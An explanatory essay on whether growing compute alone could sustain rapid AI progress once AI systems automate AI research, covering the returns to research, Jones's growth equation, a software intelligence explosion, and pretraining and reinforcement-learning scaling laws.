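# Can growing compute alone sustain rapid AI progress once AI does the research?

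## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are mostly neural networks, large mathematical functions whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. This adjustment is called "training", and the computation it takes is called "compute". Over the past decade, developers have trained each generation of models with far more compute than the one before, and researchers have found methods that get better results from the same amount of compute. Until recently, people did nearly all of that research. The leading AI companies now aim to hand it over to AI systems, and if they succeed, the number of human researchers will no longer limit the pace. Compute may then become the main input, because companies would use it to train models, run experiments and run the automated researchers themselves. Experts disagree about whether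 growth in compute would be enough to keep progress fast, whether progress might speed up even without that growth, or whether a shortage of something else might slow it.

### What goes into a better model

A model's quality depends on the compute, data, and methods used to train it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), trace AI progress to two sources. The first is using more compute and data with much the same methods. They describe GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text. The second is better "software", which they define broadly to cover the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the ways of getting good data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs around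 a model that lets it use a web browser or work through a task in stages.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) diagrams AI progress as a loop. Human researchers and AI systems use compute to find improvements, which add to a stock of methods. That stock, together with training compute and data, determines how capable the next model is. The next model then helps to find further improvements.

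Compute enters this diagram in three places:

- *Training compute* is the computation that produces a model.
- *Experimental compute* goes on test runs that inform research but never become a released model. A team might train two small models that differ in one detail, to see which learns faster. By an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.
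- *Inference compute* runs models that already exist, whether they answer customers or work as researchers. Almost no public data exist on how much of it the companies devote to research.

### Measuring progress

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some test score and a new one needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

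*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses four times as many chips, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent growth of effective training compute at about tenfold a year. Multiplying the two quantities assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. Some of the disputes described below depend on whether that is true.

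A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from compute, model size and data. Developers fit one to the results of a series of small training runs, then use it to estimate how well a larger run would perform.

*Elasticity*, a term from economics, is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more input gives about 0.5% more output, and doubling the output takes four times the input if the elasticity stays constant. With an elasticity of 1, output grows in proportion to the input.

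Capability is harder to measure, and the literature relies on two measures. The evaluation organisation METR devised the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of 39 minutes for o1, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones. This means o1 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 39 minutes, regardless of how long the model itself ran. Reaching a horizon of one month of human work, about 167 hours, would take eight doublings from there. An infinite horizon would mean that task length was no longer an obstacle, not that the model's ability was unlimited.

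The other measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, is published by the AI research organisation Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so differences are meaningful in points but not in percentages. Across many models, a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of roughly four and a half points on average, according to the slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data.

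### Taking people out of the research

"Removing human research bottlenecks" can mean automating some of the work people do or all of it. Automating only some of it raises the limit that people place on the speed of research but doesn't remove that limit. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI systems learn to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project runs ten times faster. It will not run any faster until the systems take over some of the remaining work, however much better they become at the work they already do.

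Full automation would end the dependence on human researchers. Eth and Davidson describe systems that could do the work of any remote researcher at the leading AI companies, from choosing the research question to training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add a cost condition, requiring that AI be able to make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. They call this "automatability" rather than automation because a company might still employ people for a while, out of habit or because regulation required it. The cost condition matters because a system as good as a senior researcher but a hundred times as expensive to run would leave the supply of human researchers about as important as before.

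*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) names four frictions that could hold progress back: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, compute and data may be scarce, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Full automation removes only the third, by definition, since no task would still need a human. Most of the argument is about the other three.

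The companies are not there yet, though they have moved fast. Anthropic reported, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. These are all the companies' own figures, and the percentages measure shares of work, not the speed of progress. If AI handles 26% of the work nearly alone, people are still closely involved in the rest, and the 100-day project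 shows how much that can matter.

### Three cases

The phrase "growing compute alone" can describe three situations, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

**Growing compute with unchanged methods** means building larger training runs from the same recipe. Physical compute rises while algorithmic efficiency stays constant, so four times the chips give four times the effective compute. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came close to this. So do model families such as Meta's Llama 3.1, whose models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable settings) and share their training algorithms. Scaling laws describe this case, which requires no new discoveries by humans or AI.

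**Growing compute with automated research** means that the company keeps adding chips while AI systems do the research. Some of the new chips train models, some run experiments, and some run more AI researchers, so both factors in effective compute can rise. Compute is "alone" here only in the sense that it is the one input the company has to add from outside, since the added chips also run the researchers.

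In **automated research on fixed compute**, the stock of chips stays as it is on the day AI takes over the research, so effective compute can grow only through better methods. More efficient methods let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement. If progress keeps speeding itself up in this way, the result is *software-only acceleration*. Eth and Davidson call it a "software intelligence explosion", and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls it a "software singularity". Eth and Davidson say hardware would probably keep growing, but they hold it constant to find out what software could do alone.

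Whether AI progress speeds up depends heavily on the *returns to research*, written *r*: the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes algorithms four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, about 1.4 times. In Epoch AI's simplest model, research effort equals the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by the compute that runs them. With that compute held constant, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. The model counts only thinking as research effort and leaves out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI notes that this omission may make acceleration from software alone look more likely than it is.

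The claim that AI progress would accelerate on fixed compute is much stronger than the claim that it would accelerate while compute also grows, as Epoch AI points out. Someone could reject software-only acceleration and still expect very fast progress from automated researchers with a growing supply of chips. The success of GPT-3 is good evidence about larger training runs with unchanged methods, but it is little evidence about how well automated researchers would do.

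### Who gives which answer

The people in this debate mostly know the same data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill attribute the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Four answers come up repeatedly.

Eth and Davidson think software improvements alone may be enough to sustain rapid progress. They estimate that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In their model, this means progress would accelerate after AI research is fully automated, even on fixed hardware. They expect long training runs and limited compute for experiments to slow this acceleration, but think workarounds could plausibly keep it going. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not prevent it.

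In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. Their model assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which, as they acknowledge, rules out software-only acceleration. Their result therefore describes what happens if compute is the limiting input, and cannot count as evidence against Eth and Davidson.

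Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on estimates of the returns to software research, think compute does limit progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu argued that researchers and experiments are complements, and that progress in algorithms has always depended on growing hardware. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets the limit. In an illustration from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the elasticity is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers on today's compute would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu also see data as a limit, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay the two wrote with Matthew Barnett among the works on that bottleneck.

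An improvement is *scale-dependent* if its gain grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In their reconstruction, which extrapolates from small models, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If future improvements are also scale-dependent, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find excellent methods but get only part of the benefit, because the training runs needed for the full benefit would be too large for their chips.

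## Why progress would follow compute once AI does the research

Once AI systems do the research, a company can add researchers by buying chips. With a fixed staff, doubling the chips leaves each person with twice as much computing to plan, and the later chips add less than the earlier ones did. With automated researchers, the company can double the researchers, the experiments and the size of the training runs together, so none of the three limits the others. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, similarly treats effective compute as the key input to AI development. In the model, developers divide this compute between training larger models and running more copies of the models they have.

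### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the amount of text a company can generate in a day by the amount that a day of research takes. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. These figures imply a workforce of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

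The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. But even one hundredth of the central figure would be 200,000 researchers.

There is less evidence on whether extra inference compute produces extra progress. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with different amounts of reasoning. The model did better as it used more tokens, but the comparison covers only six tasks. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, and the returns fell much faster than the returns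 to spending on human labour. That curve comes from a single run on one task. If it is typical, a company could multiply its automated staff a thousandfold and make little extra progress.

### The loop and the frictions

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and both Eth and Davidson. They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the workforce that produces still better systems.

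Other technologies have loops like this. For example, faster chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could do much more of its own research. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the work behind the next one. They estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the research workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

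They also argue that since progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth of their present researchers, a much larger workforce could plausibly speed it up a lot. This is suggestive, but the two cases may differ because a company with 20 million automated researchers may be short of chips for their experiments rather than short of researchers.

The four frictions from the previous section all weaken this loop. Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though they note that this finding rests on limited data and simple models. They call the evidence on compute mixed and expect the data constraint to vary between fields. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence about slow processes such as training runs.

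Their paper is about automated research on roughly fixed compute. If the supply of chips also grows, the workforce has a second source of growth, so the loop doesn't have to sustain itself. An equation from the economics of research shows how much each source contributes.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 of how research effort turns into technological progress. Applied to AI, it reads:

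dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast efficiency is rising at a given moment.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, doubling the number makes research only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

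The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

With constant effort, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 16% if β is 0.25 and by half if β is 1.

Now suppose research effort grows at a steady rate, g_R. Taking logarithms of the last equation and differentiating with respect to time shows that the growth rate itself changes at the proportional rate λg_R − βg_A. When efficiency is growing slowly, this expression is positive and progress speeds up. When efficiency is growing fast, it is negative and progress slows down. The two forces balance when the expression equals zero, which gives

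g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

This *r* is the returns to research. If effort doubles every year and *r* is 0.95, efficiency will grow about 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues, who use the same equation with experimental compute as the only input, calculate that at recent rates of compute growth, efficiency growth takes only months to close half the gap to its steady rate.

Steady progress therefore requires effort that keeps growing. Even an enormous one-off increase produces only a burst of progress, after which growth returns to *r* times g_R. Forethought estimates how large the burst might be if a company replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. In its simple economic model, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold. Together they speed it up about 15-fold, far less than the 900-fold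 increase in labour. After comparing several methods, Forethought gives a median estimate of an 8-fold speed-up.

Companies can't keep increasing research effort for long by hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew roughly two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the upper rate, a company with 5,000 employees would need more than a million within five years. An AI workforce can keep growing for as long as the supply of chips does.

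### Adding compute to the equation

To represent automated research, let research effort depend on two kinds of compute:

R = (A·K)^a · E^(1−a)

*K* is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and *E* is experimental compute. Research labour is *A*·*K*, where *A* is software efficiency, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same chips. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiments.

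Chan and colleagues distinguish between reducing the compute needed to run models, which lets the same chips run proportionally more researchers, and reducing the compute needed to train them, which gives the company more capable researchers. Using *A* this way treats greater capability as a proportional increase in numbers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The equation multiplies *K*, but not *E*, by *A*. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given test run, but if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the company can't run more of them. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1 here, which is more favourable to automated researchers than many critics would accept.

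Suppose now that *K* and *E* both grow at rate *g*. Research labour grows at g_A + g, since both its factors are growing, and experiments grow at *g*. Weighting the two gives

g_R = a(g_A + g) + (1−a)g = a·g_A + g

Substituting this into g_A = r·g_R and collecting the terms in g_A gives

g_A = r·g / (1 − a·r)

The numerator is the progress that growing compute would produce if better software did not help research. The denominator accounts for feedback, since part of every improvement returns as extra research labour. This feedback doubles the growth rate when a·r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when a·r is 0.9.

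As long as a·r stays below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller further improvement, and the total feedback is finite. The long-run rate of progress, g_A, is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, *g*, so halving *g* halves g_A. If compute stops growing, efficiency continues to rise, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

When a·r is above 1, there is no steady rate of progress, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last even on fixed compute (software-only acceleration). The equation then implies that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible, so Forethought adds a ceiling on how good software can become. When a·r is exactly 1, progress is steady on fixed compute and accelerates if compute grows.

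Much of the disagreement described in the previous section comes from using different values of *a*. Whitfill and colleagues in effect set it to zero, so growth is *r* times *g*. Chan and colleagues set it to 1 in their calculation, as does Epoch AI's simplest model, so acceleration requires only that *r* exceed 1. Forethought uses a median of 0.5, so *r* must exceed 2. However, its published *r* already includes the weight of labour, so its median estimate of 1.2 corresponds to 2.4 in the notation here.

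Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate on fixed compute. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, and leave out experiments and data. Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the first nine take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

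A modest change in the assumed role of experiments can reverse that result. If the same exponents applied to labour and experiments together, and experiments had a weight of one third, a·r would be about 0.93. Each doubling would then take about 5% longer than the one before, so progress on fixed compute would gradually slow rather than accelerate. The comparison is rough, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors, and their estimates may already include some of compute's contribution. A growing supply of chips would keep progress fast whether progress on fixed compute would accelerate or slow.

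### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose *r* is 0.95, *a* is 0.67, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips. Growth rates in the formulas are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, so *g* is ln 3.3, or about 1.19.

With automated researchers, a·r is 0.64, and efficiency's growth rate, g_A, is 0.95 × 1.19 / 0.36, or about 3.1. Efficiency therefore grows about 23-fold a year. Chips grow 3.3-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows roughly 75-fold a year.

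If people supplied the labour instead, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year and the same *r*, *a* and compute growth, research effort would grow at a rate of 0.71. Efficiency would then grow about 2-fold a year, and effective compute about 6.5-fold. Faster hiring would help only a little. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would grow 2.6-fold.

Most of the difference between 2-fold and 23-fold growth comes from better software making the AI researchers who write it more productive. Without that feedback, replacing people with AI researchers whose number grew as fast as the chips would raise efficiency growth only from 2-fold to 3.1-fold a year.

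The feedback also makes the result extremely sensitive to *r*. The table shows the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency for several values of *r*, assuming *a* is 0.67 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Human staff growing 1.6-fold a year | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.7-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.95 | 2-fold | 23-fold |
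| 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 1,500-fold |

Published estimates of *r* are uncertain enough to cover this whole range. The figures in the human column barely change across it, while those in the automated column range from ordinary progress to a rate that isn't credible.

The weight of labour, *a*, also matters, and 0.67 may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight in research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* were 0.33, automated research would raise efficiency about 5-fold a year.

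Slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. If the supply of chips grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold (half the logarithmic growth rate), efficiency would grow a little under 5-fold a year. With λ at 0.6, if the supply stopped growing once efficiency was rising 23-fold a year, efficiency growth would fall to just under 5-fold a year after about 17 months and to about 2-fold after four years. In this model, progress depends on compute growth in the long run, but a freeze would take years to have its full effect.

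The 23-fold figure is so large mainly because of three assumptions. One is that the exponents stay constant. As Chan and colleagues note, economists have tested equations like this on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. Growth of 23-fold a year is far outside that range. Some problems also have to be solved in order, and adding researchers doesn't shorten the sequence.

The example also assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, which is the most favourable case. Suppose instead that AI and people each supply half of labour's weight in research, and that the number of people still grows 1.6-fold a year. Efficiency then grows about 3.8-fold a year, much closer to the human case than to full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead has a separate parameter for how well AI research labour substitutes for human researchers across different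 tasks. Counting researchers could, however, understate what AI adds. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not equal one genius, in which case a more capable model would be worth more than a proportional increase in numbers.

Finally, the example puts no limit on efficiency. Forethought guesses that software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten when AI first takes over the research. Growth of 23-fold a year would use up six factors of ten in about four and a half years and sixteen in about twelve. Growth would start to slow before then, because in Forethought's model *r* falls with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

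## What more training compute buys in loss and capability

The equations above measure progress in effective compute, which is an input. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much better a model becomes with ten times as much effective compute. They mostly judge this by how well the model predicts text and how it scores on tests.

Developers can also use compute in different ways. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts problems, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. After training, a developer can use more inference compute by letting the model reason longer before it answers. The returns on these three uses differ considerably, and the evidence is much better for pretraining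 than for the other two.

### Pretraining, from Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss followed a *power law*, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. They concluded that a developer should use most of any additional compute to train a bigger model rather than to train on more text. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the text 1.8 times as long.

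Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling for every tenfold increase in compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on most tests, though Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Since the compute was about the same, the new balance of size and text counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

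Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is a floor that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited text. These two terms together are the *reducible loss*, the only part that more compute can remove.

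Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6·*N*·*D*. When *N* and *D* are chosen to minimize loss for a given amount of compute, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and reducible loss is proportional to compute^−0.154. (The exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28).) Ten times the compute therefore cuts reducible loss by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70).

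The constants turned out to be wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and Erdil, with Matthew Barnett and Josh You, reconstructed the data from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and fitted the same formula again, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*. They got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The original constants imply that DeepMind should have spent Chinchilla's budget on about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which contradicts the paper's other two estimation methods. The refitted constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built. The correction matters less for the returns to compute. Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 34% under the refitted constants, compared with 30% under the original ones.

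*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating formulas like these as local descriptions, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2020 and 2022 papers fitted their laws to completed runs and did not check the predictions at larger scales. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek ran such a check in 2024.

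### In what sense the returns diminish

The table starts from Chinchilla's compute budget and applies the original constants, assuming the best split between parameters and text each time.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in loss from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 1.93 | |
| 10 | 0.169 | 1.86 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 1.81 | 0.050 |
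| 1,000 | 0.083 | 1.77 | 0.035 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and each step removes 30% less loss than the step before. The marginal return falls faster. An extra unit of compute reduces the loss about a fourteenth as much at ten times Chinchilla's compute as it does at Chinchilla's. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times under the refit. The first tenfold increase lowers total loss by less than 4%.

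However, multiplying compute by a given factor removes the same share of the reducible loss at every scale in the table. Exponential growth in compute can therefore produce fairly steady progress, but if methods didn't change, the progress would end when compute stopped growing.

### From loss to ability

A small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the end of a stock phrase. A model that learns to add will do better on the few tokens that give the answer to a sum, but this barely changes the average. For example, given the sizes and training data of Gopher and Chinchilla, the original formula gives losses of 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%, so Chinchilla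 made almost a fifth fewer errors.

Researchers see similar gains when they compare test scores with compute across many models. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* examines results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, it rose about 17 points, though with much more scatter.

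The flat stretch below 10^24 operations is typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score on any one benchmark as an S-shaped function of a model's underlying capability. Scores barely move while the benchmark is too hard, rise clearly in the middle, and level off near the top. To get around this, Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single scale on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of that scale.

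### Points on the index

Cunningham and colleagues report 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, which is about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points per tenfold increase.

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the index by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index. Measured that way, 1% more compute gives about 6.5% more capability, which looks like steeply increasing returns. The same models would show diminishing returns on loss, so whether returns to compute diminish depends on the measure.

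A more practical problem with the 6.5 is that models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods, so a regression across models may count some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an average slope of 0.168 on their original scale. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the new scale, the average slope is about 4 points per natural-log unit, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute.

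This is better evidence about growing compute with unchanged methods, but there isn't much of it. Each family has only four models, and the three slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. Meta also trained the models within each family on similar amounts of text, so compute grew mainly through model size. The Chinchilla formula implies that increasing model size and text together would have achieved more. The true figure for unchanged methods may well lie between 4 and 6.5.

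### Whether the sum comes out right

If the slopes and growth rates are about right, the contributions of compute and efficiency should add up to how fast the best models have improved. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts this at about 15 points a year since April 2024, and most estimates from other periods and fits are about a point higher or lower.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth, compute contributes 9.8 points a year with a slope of 6.5, or 6 points with a slope of 4. Estimates of efficiency growth vary more. Cunningham and colleagues list 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 6-fold and a range of 1- to 50-fold. The table adds the contributions from compute and efficiency.

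| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Points a year, slope of 6.5 | Points a year, slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 6-fold | 21.4 | 13.2 |
| 10-fold | 24.7 | 15.2 |

Two different accounts come close to 15. In one, the slope is steep, efficiency grows slowly, and compute supplies nearly 60% of the progress. In the other, the slope is shallow, efficiency grows quickly, and compute supplies about 40%. They fit equally well because researchers usually infer efficiency from the progress that compute doesn't explain, so the less progress they attribute to a tenfold increase in compute, the more they attribute to better methods. Combining the highest slope with the highest efficiency estimate counts some of the progress twice, which is why that corner of the table far exceeds 15.

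So the sum is right, but this is a weak test. Under either account, growing compute with unchanged methods would have produced roughly 6 to 10 points a year, well below the actual rate.

The period before April 2024 is a harder test for the steeper slope of 6.5. The index rose only about 8 points a year in that period. Training compute had been growing fast for over a decade, and at that slope it should have added almost 10 points a year even without better methods. Either the slope is too high, or the compute used for the best models grew more slowly in those years than the average suggests. The early index scores are also uncertain, so this comparison shouldn't be given too much weight. Progress roughly doubled in speed when developers turned to reasoning models, and pretraining laws don't describe how those models improve.

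### Reinforcement learning

RL began as a very small part of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure and reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

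Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what such increases buy. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The pass rate followed a saturating curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, a model trained with a tenth of C_mid gets 9% of the possible gain. Ten times as much compute takes it to 50%, and another ten times to 91%. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points, because the model is already close to the ceiling.

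The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, stayed close to the extrapolation. This matters for automated research too, because a team that can forecast a long run from its early part needs less experimental compute to choose between methods.

Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other common adjustments, such as changing the order in which the model sees the problems, mostly affected how quickly it approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and did worse in long ones. A bigger model also helps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger of their two models matched the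 smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

The formula describes one fixed model on one fixed set of problems, so its ceilings aren't limits on RL in general. The team increased compute by going through the same problems repeatedly, and harder problems or a larger model would give a new curve. A pass rate also can't exceed 100%, so any curve fitted to it has to flatten somewhere.

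Work from 2026 suggests that most RL runs never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating curve with a logarithmic one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. Extrapolation worked well only up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and was less reliable in coding and planning. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a three-phase curve for one widely used RL method and finds that it fits well across three models, so saturation in runs of that kind seems real.

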